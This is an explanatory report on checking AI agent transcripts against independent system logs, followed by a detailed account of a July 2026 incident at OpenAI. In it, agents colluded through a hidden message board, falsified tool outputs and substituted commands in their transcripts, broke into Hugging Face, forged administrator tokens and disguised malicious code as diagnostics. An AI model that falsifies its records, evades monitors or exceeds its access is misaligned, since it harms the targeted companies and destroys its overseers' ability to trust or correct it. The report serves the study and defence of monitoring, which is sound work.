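| 0.10 seconds | `sync_cache.sh` starts | close in time, and the reply contains the script's name |
| 0.15 seconds | `curl`, a file-transfer program, starts | `sync_cache.sh` started it |
| 0.16 seconds | `curl` opens a private key | same program |
| 0.20 seconds | `curl` connects to `drop.example.net` | same program |

The reply contains neither the key's file name nor the outside address. Only the chain of programs, each starting the next, connects the theft to the model's instruction.

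The single tool call matches the system log, so the comparer has to start from the log and check whether the task explains each event. But one tool call can produce many events. In another of Bühler and colleagues' examples, a few lines of code in a single call made 35 connections to look up seven titles. Nearly all the extra detail in a system log is harmless, so reporting everything the transcript omits would make the few events that matter hard to find.

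AgentSpy checks the log against fixed rules. It raises an alert if a program reads secrets such as private keys, changes files outside the agent's workspace, runs from an untrusted location, gains extra privileges, or contacts an address not on the task's list. In tests with altered skills, the rules caught four of five kinds of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

Bühler and colleagues also used the system log to find behavior that the test results didn't reveal. They had an agent do 77 tasks three times each with each of three models, and selected the tasks on which all three runs passed the tests. In 7% of these cases the agent had read the files used for grading, and in 18% it had done things unrelated to the task.

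### Actions that happen after the agent has finished

AgentSight follows only the agent and the programs descended from it, and looks for a match within half a second of a reply. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats both methods. An agent writes a script and adds it to cron, the Linux program that runs jobs at set times. An hour later, cron starts the script, which gives an attacker control of a command line. By then the agent has closed, and the script is a descendant of cron, not of the agent.

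AgentLoupe gives each request to the model a number and attaches it to whatever the agent touches:

1. A program that the agent starts inherits the number of the current request.
2. When that program writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the number to the file.
3. When any other program opens or runs the file, it takes on the number too.
4. If that program then makes a network connection, the log entry includes the number.

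In the cron attack, the script has the number of the original request and passes it to the connection it opens an hour later. Bao and colleagues tested this and recovered the complete chain. In a second test, one agent session left a harmful command in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions, and a later session read the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

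The numbers can also spread too far. If an agent edits a settings file that dozens of programs read, all of them could be linked to the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each independent request a new number and by blocking some transfers, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how many false links remain or how many true ones the tool misses.

Running these tools costs little time. The figures below show how much longer an agent took with each one switched on.

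| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Zheng and colleagues timed each task three times and Bao and colleagues five times, on different machines and with different versions of the agent. Most of the tasks took under three minutes, and one extra request from the agent to its model can easily add a few seconds. The differences between the two measurements of AgentSight are therefore probably noise.

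The accuracy of these tools is much less certain than their speed. AgentSight and AgentLoupe have so far reported a few case studies each and no error rates, and none of the three projects altered transcripts to test whether its tool would detect the change. Published AI control evaluations, which test how well a monitor catches a model that is trying to do harm, have generally given the monitor the agent's output or transcript but no second record.

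The tools also run on the machine they observe. AgentSpy's log of system events, for instance, stays inside the agent's virtual machine until the run ends, so an agent that gained administrator rights there might be able to change it. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their monitor outside the machine. Sending log entries to another machine immediately, as Mandiant advises, would also help.

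### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks, and the agent tampers with its transcript in 10 of them. A check catches 90% of tampered runs and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones:

*true alarms* = 10 × 0.90 = 9  
*false alarms* = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only 9 of the 209 alarms, or about 4%, are real. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about ordinary intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Intrusions make up so little of a computer's activity that a detector's usefulness is limited more by its false-alarm rate than by the share of intrusions it catches.

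The obvious remedy is to require a second check with the same error rates to agree. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, then

*true alarms* = 10 × 0.90² ≈ 8  
*false alarms* = 9,990 × 0.02² ≈ 4

The company loses about one true alarm and gets rid of nearly 200 false ones. The second check only has to examine the 209 runs that the first one flagged, not all 10,000, so it can be slow or expensive, such as a careful reading by a person.

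The weak point is the assumption that the checks are independent. Suppose one check compares the transcript with the process log and the other compares the same transcript with the firewall's log. If a bug drops tool calls from the transcript, as happened with SWE-agent, both checks will find events with no matching transcript entry and flag a clean run. If this happens in 1% of clean runs and each check's false-alarm rate is still 2%, the shared bug causes half of each check's false alarms.

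| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the run | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Either of two independent checks flags it | 10 | 396 | 2% |
| Both of two independent checks flag it | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Both flag it, but they share the bug | 8 | 101 | 7% |

With the shared bug, the second check removes only about half the false alarms. Fixing the bug would help far more than adding a third check against the same transcript. Mismatched clocks and the timing gaps that affected the rootkit scanners can cause shared false alarms in the same way.

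The usefulness of a check depends on how common the problem is. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A check with a 2% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 2,800 harmless runs along with those six. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The same check would have flagged about nine of those and two harmless runs, so roughly four in five alarms would have been real. A check that works well on a small set of difficult tests may therefore produce mostly false alarms when a company applies it to all its agents.

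Small tests also cannot show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. AgentSpy raised no false alarms in 50 runs, but a tool that wrongly flags 2% of clean runs has a 36% chance of doing equally well. Testers would need about 150 clean runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. They would need about 15,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.02%, which is an average of two false alarms in the example of 10,000 runs.

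## OpenAI, July 2026: agents that falsified entries in their transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI falsified entries in their transcripts. Investigators later found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%. The agents were trying to fool an automated check that OpenAI was not running.

Most of the public evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them transcripts with full chains of thought and free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, but did not pay them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they state that, except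 where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as their account.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular vulnerability. As in Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests, the agent proves it succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of text, the *flag*. Some tasks are impossible because the vulnerability doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

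OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated workspace. They weren't supposed to communicate, but they all installed software through the same package service. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 198 (93%) were unsolved.

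About 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly on 11 and 12 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face's findings the next day.

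### Why the agents wanted clean transcripts

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the correct flag without breaking into anything. But some had read in the research paper describing the test that a correct flag counted only if the agent had used the intended vulnerability.

The agents concluded that a language model would read their transcripts and probably look for the first place where the flag appeared. If an agent had already seen its flag, the others called it "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify it.

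The agents were wrong about what the test required. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had worked out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, which did not improve their scores.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the break-in was itself partly an attempt to cover up cheating. Wijk and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its count, 97 cited learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 89 cited finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully.

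To satisfy the imagined scorer, a poisoned agent had to make a break-in appear in its transcript, which required only adding false entries. It also had to remove the earlier entry in which it had seen the flag, which required altering a stored record. The agents learned to add false entries but apparently not to remove the earlier one.

At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear intent to tamper with their transcripts, or about 50% under looser criteria. One agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, devoted more than 15% of its assignments to this goal. Attempts to deceive people were much rarer. In one of the clearest cases, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics.

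### What happened to each record

| Record | What agents did to it | Result up to 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| Log files in the agent's workspace | edited and deleted them | no effect on the transcripts |
| New tool calls in the transcript | falsified outputs and, later, commands | false entries in at least 96 transcripts |
| Earlier entries in the transcript | tried to edit or delete them | no successful attempt found |
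| Chain of thought | no manipulation found | openly described the tampering |

The log files in the workspace were the easiest to change, but a separate mechanism recorded OpenAI's transcripts. Most agents suspected this. One wrote that its local log was "Not source of truth", and others deleted entries anyway in case it helped. The edits could have misled anyone who had only the local logs. Comparing those logs with the transcripts would have exposed the edits, because the agents could change only the logs.

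The false entries in the transcripts became more convincing over three days. On 9 July agents could add invented text to a tool's real output, and at least 30 had done so by the end of the day. Early on 11 July they learned to replace the output completely. Later that morning they could make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. The 96 transcripts include examples of the earlier methods, so the command shown was not always false.

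The steps an agent took to prepare the falsification remained visible in the transcript, so a careful reader could tell where the tool calls stopped being trustworthy. Several agents also apparently crashed their own runs while experimenting with the technique.

The 7% figure applies only to agents that used the message board, where the methods spread. The 96 agents are probably less than 1% of all the agents OpenAI launched.

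Removing earlier entries was harder. The agents noticed that their workspaces sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. Some tried to cause such a restart deliberately. A successful attempt might have left no trace in the transcript, so the investigators could not rule one out from the transcript alone. But a restart did not erase the message board, where the agents had reported repeated failures. Wijk and colleagues are therefore fairly confident that no agent had succeeded by 13 July.

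The reviewers cannot say the same of the following week, which was outside the review period. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may have given them new ways to change stored records.

### How the investigators noticed

In one transcript, an agent appeared to run `echo REAL; sleep`, which should print "REAL" and then pause. The output was "SPOOFTEST", and the agent wrote in its reasoning that the command had returned immediately and that the falsification had worked.

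In this case, the output contradicted the command, and the agent explained why in its reasoning. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the evidence that the pause was missing seems to come from the agent's own remark.

Another agent tested the method by displaying a command that should have created a file and produced a particular output. The output was false and the file did not exist. The agent had in effect cross-checked the displayed command against the contents of the disk.

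The investigators nearly missed all this. The transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of words or word fragments each, so GPT-5.6 Sol searched them for one kind of behaviour at a time. An early search for deception did not pick up the falsified calls. The investigators learned of them only on their third visit, in mid-August, about five weeks after the first falsified calls. They had already submitted a draft of their report after each of the first two visits. They then ran a search specifically for tampering and found the 96 transcripts by following up its results.

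Even this search missed cases that Wijk and colleagues already knew about. One was the agent that had started the message board, although in its reasoning it explained what it was testing and celebrated when the test worked. They think the search missed such cases mainly because the falsification was complex and ran in the background, where GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble following it. Missing pieces of transcripts may also have hidden some cases. The researchers expect the true number to be somewhat higher than 96 but do not estimate by how much.

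GPT-5.6 Sol was also a questionable choice of reader, since it had taken part in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it summarised the malicious code disguised as network diagnostics, it did not make clear that the disguise was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the case was. The investigators found no sign that the model was lying to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had been.

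Every falsified call that OpenAI found was a small and obvious test. This offers limited reassurance, because this kind of search finds the obvious cases. If an agent had displayed a sensible command with a plausible result, nothing in the tool call itself would have looked wrong.

There are better reasons to think subtle cases were rare. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents would have had to progress from crude tests to undetectable ones, and that some intermediate cases should have turned up. They also saw no messages announcing such a success, though they did not search thoroughly. The agents also had little time. They learned to substitute one command for another at about 8:30 a.m. on 11 July, and a large share of the runs stopped for unknown reasons about 17 hours later. Many agents probably never submitted an answer.

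### The chain of thought as a second record

An agent's reasoning and its tools' output are stored in the same transcript, but the reasoning comes directly from the model, while the output comes from the machine the agent is working on. By tampering with that machine, the agents could falsify the output but not the reasoning, so the reasoning could expose the false output.

The chain of thought is still not an independent record, because the agent writes it. An agent could have falsely written there that it had found the flag honestly, though none seems to have tried. One agent asked itself whether its thoughts were logged at all, and a search found no evidence of agents planning to disguise their reasoning.

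This is odd, since a scorer that could read the whole transcript would also have seen the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training may explain it, because OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising models for what they write in their chains of thought. The models may therefore never have learned to account for who reads those chains of thought. The agents may also have picked up the idea from the paper about the test.

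The chain of thought was useful because the agents did not treat it as evidence. The Berkeley intruder's keystrokes were useful for a similar reason, but he could not have typed commands without the printer recording them. An agent that expects someone to read its reasoning might be able to leave out the incriminating part.

OpenAI already had software that monitors chains of thought but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic as a guide to future incidents, because OpenAI used its knowledge of this one to improve the monitor. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.

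### Two accounts of the same tampering

The two reports published on 26 August appear to contradict each other. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that agents used their method "to alter outputs in our actual transcripts".

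OpenAI had probably seen this finding, because the investigators sent the company a draft on 19 August and it replied with comments and redactions. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Neither report discusses the disagreement.

The falsified entries were false at source, meaning that the logging system accurately stored false output from the tool system. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed a transcript entry after OpenAI had stored it. If OpenAI meant only that nobody altered its stored logs, its statement is consistent with the evidence up to 13 July.

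But that reading of "affected" is strained. A monitor that read the transcript would have seen "SPOOFTEST" recorded as the output of a command that never ran. It makes little difference to someone relying on the log whether the false output entered before or after the log was written.

OpenAI may instead have meant a different set of logs. It doesn't say which logs its graders and monitors see, and the grader in this test checked only the flag. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scoring model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like theirs. If OpenAI has a separate and accurate record of the commands that ran, comparing it with the transcripts would settle the question and show how many false entries the search missed.

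*The agents used better integrity primitives*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that OpenAI's statement "has been proved false". This goes a little too far, because either of these explanations could make the statement technically true. But the investigators' finding is more specific, and they give examples from the transcripts. Until OpenAI explains what it meant, it is safer to conclude that tool outputs in its transcripts can be false even when nobody has changed the stored file.

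### Which record would expose a subtle case

Neither report describes checking the transcripts against a record of what the machines ran. A hypothetical example shows what such a check could find.

Suppose an agent has worked out its flag without letting it appear in the transcript. It writes an attack that looks plausible but doesn't work. The transcript shows the agent running the attack, waiting 40 seconds and receiving the flag. The command, output and duration are consistent, and the agent has kept its plan out of its reasoning. It could have produced this entry by running a different command instead, or by running the attack and replacing its output.

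| Record | Real break-in | Another command ran | Attack ran and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | attack, then flag | attack, then flag | attack, then flag |
| Programs started on the agent's machine | attack | another program | attack |
| Data sent by the target | flag | no flag | no flag |

A record of the programs that started would expose the agent if it had run a different command from the one in its transcript. The comparer would find an attack in the transcript with no matching program, and a program with no matching entry in the transcript. But if the attack ran and failed, this record would agree with the transcript. A log of exit codes might help, as it did when Dai and colleagues tested falsified results, but only if the agent couldn't tamper with it, because one of OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify exit codes too.

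A record of what the target sent would expose both kinds of falsification. In ExploitGym, the target runs in a separate container from the agent's workspace, so data from the target could provide evidence from the other end of the connection, as the National Computer Security Center did for Berkeley. The record would have to include the content of the target's replies, because a failed attack also produces traffic.

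Agents also built altered versions of many targets that were easy to break into, and tried to get the test to load them. The investigators never saw this succeed. If it had, the target's report of a break-in would have been accurate, but about the altered program instead of the original. To catch this, the comparer would also need to check a fingerprint of the target's software against the original.

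The testers could also repeat the attack by running the agent's code against a fresh copy of the target with a new, unpredictable flag. An attack that works should retrieve the new flag. Some genuine attacks succeed only occasionally, so the testers would need several attempts before treating a failure as evidence of cheating.

By 9 July an agent had gained full control of the virtual machine around its workspace, so a record of programs kept inside that machine would not have been independent. The agents could have reached AgentSpy's log too. An independent record would have to come from the hypervisor or another outside system and go straight to a separate computer.

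The LessWrong essay proposes that the system that runs tool calls should sign a record of each call with a key the agent doesn't have, and link the records in a hash chain. This would help only if the signing system ran outside the agent's reach, as the essay specifies, because a system the agent had tampered with would put a valid signature on a false output. The hash chain would help expose later deletions, including those caused by restarts, provided someone kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

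The agents' own signatures had a similar limit. On 13 July, the agents began signing important messages after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys, and they signed 429 messages that day. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that either was true. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

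OpenAI plans to add sensors to the machines that host its agents, mainly to detect unusual activity and attempts to gain extra privileges. These sensors could also supply the missing record of which programs ran, but OpenAI would have to store the sensor data where the agents cannot change it and routinely compare it with the transcripts. OpenAI does not list this comparison among the sensors' uses.

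## How investigators checked the OpenAI records against each other

The transcripts from July 2026 were open to doubt both because of falsified entries and because OpenAI had selected which ones to hand over. The three outside investigators therefore needed to know how many relevant transcripts were missing. They could estimate this by using the agents' message board as a second record. The board was on Artifactory, the shared package service, and OpenAI had copied it separately from the transcripts.

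### Tracing messages to their writers

Agents posted messages by creating folders on Artifactory, with each message as the folder's name. The first message on the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, which an agent posted to ask for ideas about a task it thought was impossible. If that agent's transcript is in the collection, it should contain the tool call that created the folder, so the folder's name can be used to match the message to the transcript.

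Wijk and colleagues used this in a completeness check with three steps:

1. Draw 100 messages at random from the copy of the board, leaving out files.
2. Search every transcript for the action that wrote each message.
3. Count the messages for which the search finds no writer.

A message with no identified writer suggests that a transcript, or part of one, is missing, though the search could also have failed. GPT-5.6 Sol did the searching, with instructions to try other methods if the first found nothing.

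The investigators first ran the check in early August on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, picked from a random sample of 2,000, and found the writers of 25% of them.

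OpenAI then widened the set to include the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the board's storage area followed by `zz`, the prefix the agents gave their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 with the earlier ones. In a new sample of 100 messages, the search found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages. It identified only the agent for six more and found no writer for the remaining one.

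Small samples leave a wide margin of error. Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives a 95% interval for the true share when a sample of *n* messages has a traced share *p*:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 3 of 15, *p* is 0.2 and *n* is 15, and the interval runs from 7% to 45%.

| Transcripts | Messages in the sample | Traced to | Number traced | 95% interval |
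|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 285, first search | 15 about the attack | an agent | 3 | 7% to 45% |
| about 285, OpenAI's search | the same 15 | an agent | 6 | 20% to 64% |
| about 285, OpenAI's larger sample | about 300 about the attack | an agent | about 75 | 20% to 30% |
| about 1,300 | 100 of all kinds | an exact action | 93 | 86% to 97% |
| about 1,300 | the same 100 | an agent | 99 | 95% to 99.8% |

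The intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the search. The first search evidently missed at least three of the six writers, which made the collection look less complete than it was. OpenAI's larger sample settled the question by putting the share of agent activity in the first set at only about 30%, even allowing for some missed writers.

This result changed the investigation. On 3 August the investigators had offered to finish using only the transcripts they had, as long as they could explain what might be missing, and OpenAI had accepted. In their 7 August draft, they reported that these transcripts seemed to contain a minority of the activity. OpenAI confirmed this five days later and invited them back to study the wider set. They found the falsified tool calls during that visit.

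### The seven messages without an exact match

Of the six messages traced only to an agent, three dated from 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The last was posted by a background program that the agent had set to post a message whenever anyone on its machine used a common archiving tool. The machine was therefore still running, and the transcript had probably broken off early.

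Two more came from a single agent, from a period that a restart had erased from its transcript. In its reasoning, the agent remarked on seeing messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. The investigators could not explain the sixth. (Their published breakdown adds up to 101 messages, apparently because it lists one of them twice.)

The wider set therefore included nearly all the agents that wrote on the board, but not everything they did. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these agents produced well over 95% of the messages and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. A separate calculation, based on the number and length of the restarts, suggested that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity was lost in them, which fits the tracing result.

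A sample of 100 messages can't support a claim much stronger than "well over 95%". If a group of missing agents had written 1% of the board's roughly 63,000 messages, the sample would have had a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of theirs. That 1% is about 630 messages, or as many as a dozen average agents wrote. The check also couldn't detect an agent that read the board and joined the attack without posting, however large the sample.

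### Why the search had to start from the board

Checking that each message in the transcripts also appeared on the board would have been easier, but like looking up a trimmed transcript's remaining calls in a process log, it can't reveal what is missing. If an agent's transcript was missing, there would have been no messages from it to look up, so even the first 285 transcripts would have seemed complete.

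The investigators later built a collection of messages from the transcripts to sort them by subject. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most important messages that agents had written or read in each stretch of transcript. Wijk and colleagues point out that this collection could not have identified missing transcripts. It contained about 110,000 seemingly different messages, more than the board's total of just over 70,000 messages and files. They think most of the excess came from messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because the messages were too long.

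A search in this direction could also have tested whether anyone had deleted messages from the board. If Artifactory accepted a message that is missing from the copy, somebody may have removed it. The investigators would have to check Artifactory's reply to each attempt to tell deleted messages from failed ones. They instead searched the transcripts for agents trying to edit or delete messages, and found some attempts but none that succeeded.

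### Rebuilding the times of actions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Without those times, the investigators could not tell which agent discovered something first or match an action with an event elsewhere.

They found clock readings inside the transcripts. An agent sometimes ran the `date` command, or received a web page whose header gave the time, often because it had internet access it was not supposed to have. For some agents they also used the time at which Artifactory recorded the first message. If entry *k*₁ of a transcript has a known time *t*₁ and entry *k*₂ has a known time *t*₂, the estimate for an entry *k* between them is

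*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*k* − *k*₁) / (*k*₂ − *k*₁)

Suppose an agent's clock shows 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so the estimate is 10:10. This assumes that every step takes equally long. If the first step after entry 200 was a command that ran for 20 minutes, the agent reached entry 220 at about 10:23, and the estimate is about 13 minutes too early.

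Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding one known reading at a time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

The 12-second figure makes the estimates look more accurate than they are, because clock readings tend to come in clusters. A hidden reading usually had another close by, while many ordinary actions did not. A better test used exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Ten of these had a clock reading, and the readings were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between readings, and their estimated times were right to within a few minutes. But ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all estimates were worse than that, there would still be about a 6% chance that a sample of ten included none of them.

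OpenAI was able to supply those 20 timestamps, so it had some other record of when tool calls happened. That record might also help show which commands really ran, depending on what it contains and whether the agents could access it.

OpenAI's technical report offers another comparison, since it has its own timeline. The times below are in UTC.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
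| Start of the main message board | 8 July, 23:00 | 8 July, 16:01 |
| Agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 9:40 | 10 July, 9:41 |
| Hugging Face server discloses its own files | 11 July, about 4:40 | 11 July, 4:38 |
| Agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

Three of the four rows agree closely, but this is weaker support than it looks because the investigators took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. The seven-hour difference in the first row is probably there because the two times mark different events. According to the investigators, the agent that started the board sent its first message seven hours after discovering that it could create folders. OpenAI's time fits the first folder, and the investigators' time fits the first message.

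The investigators could connect some events across the two records using approximate times. On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned on the board that an experiment with tool calls should stop because the volunteers had all fallen silent. The transcripts show that seven agents stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. The experiment probably crashed the seven agents, although the investigators did not have time to confirm this.

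Other questions require more accurate times than these. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call shortly before the agent whose announcement spread the method did, but the investigators can't rule out that an error in the recorded times put these events in the wrong order.

### Three alerts

Investigators compared the transcripts with the board weeks after the attack. OpenAI's security staff had earlier chances to notice what the agents were doing, and OpenAI describes three alerts.

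| Date | What set off the alert | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a program probing network ports inside the research systems | An ExploitGym test was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had failed under heavy use by agents the night before | Somebody had taken administrator control of it and added a user and plugins | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weakness; tests resumed on 7 July |
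| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual requests linked to Artifactory's access rights | The activity came from ExploitGym | Began stopping the tests that day |

All three alerts came from monitoring machines and networks, not from anyone reading a transcript. The first alert led to the essential facts two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. In late May, an internal team had also seen agents using a board and reaching the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

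The third alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began shutting down the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's password stores, took control of a machine underneath Artifactory and created an administrator account. As at Bangladesh Bank, much of the damage came after the first evidence was available.

### How the two companies' records met

Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. When the 19 July alert came, nobody at OpenAI had a reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

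The agents had kept stolen data and attack programs outside both companies, in somebody else's online storage account whose login details had leaked. OpenAI's staff traced the account, preserved its contents, and on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among them. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, but it had already replaced two that an intruder had taken. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the intrusion by making this request.

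Three details appeared in both companies' evidence:

| Detail | In OpenAI's evidence | In Hugging Face's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | among the agents' stored files | replaced after the intrusion |
| A hostname | the address of OpenAI's Artifactory | found during its investigation |
| An outside storage account | the agents' store for data and programs | found during its investigation |

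Two different intruders can steal or find the same password, so OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname was much stronger evidence because it belonged to an OpenAI server, and the storage account tied the agents' files to the same intruder. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day.

Hugging Face's records were independent of OpenAI but not entirely of the agents, which had administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's systems. That mattered little here, because investigators need only one trace of an intruder's address to find a match, so the intruder has to remove every trace to prevent one.

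Investigators made the match a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. They might have made it on 17 July, when the companies first spoke, if Hugging Face had already found the hostname and either company had thought to compare evidence. OpenAI could then have stopped the tests before the agents broke further into its own systems on 19 July. In 1986, telephone bills in Virginia similarly went unused until Berkeley asked about them.

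### What the comparison could not settle

The completeness check assumes that the copy of the board is complete. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, but Wijk and colleagues warn that agents had administrator access by 19 July and could have deleted or edited messages that day. They think this is unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the period of risk was longer. On 13 July agents stole the key Artifactory used to sign access tokens and forged an administrator token with it. They left the key and the code for forging tokens in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. Agents running a different model found both on 19 July and used them successfully. For six days, any agent that found these files could probably have made itself an administrator. The investigators had no transcripts from 14 July onwards to search for deletions.

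The agents also communicated outside the copied board, using their first board in a different part of Artifactory and exchanging files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The investigators found this plausible but did not examine it closely. Tracing messages would not reveal an agent that used only another channel, because it would be missing from both the copy and the wider set of transcripts.

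OpenAI supplied both records, a common cause of the kind described earlier. The investigators could ask for data but could not retrieve it themselves. If a fault or a person at OpenAI had removed the same agent from the board and the transcripts, the two records would still have agreed. There is no sign of this. OpenAI gave a formal assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and it confirmed the unwelcome finding that its first selection left out most of the activity. But the investigators had to trust OpenAI on this, and they also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the report partly because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders.

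The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the tracing. The model's own part in the incident matters less here than when it had to judge whether an agent was being deceptive, because a person can check its claim that a particular tool call created a particular folder by looking at the call. A false claim that no call created a folder is harder to check, but it would make the transcripts look less complete than they are. In other work for the investigation, the model invented differences between two sets of transcripts and left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice the missing data for some time.

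Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report had more than 100. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none.

### Would signed records have helped?

The LessWrong essay that called for signed and chained records of tool calls argues that keeping such records is an old and mostly solved problem. It also recommends timestamps and keys that protect earlier entries if an intruder takes over later, as in Schneier and Kelsey's design. It recommends that any machine that receives a model or credentials use remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of what software the machine started with.

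| Problem in July | Would these measures have solved it? |
|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | yes |
| Entries lost when a machine restarted | yes, if another machine stored the records |
| False tool outputs | only if the signing system could see what really ran |
| Later actions by background programs | no, because only the tool call that started the program would have an entry |
| Transcripts missing from the collection | only if somebody outside OpenAI had a list of all the runs |

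The essay is right about the first two, exact times and a numbered log on another machine. Both are ordinary precautions that would have made much of the investigators' work unnecessary.

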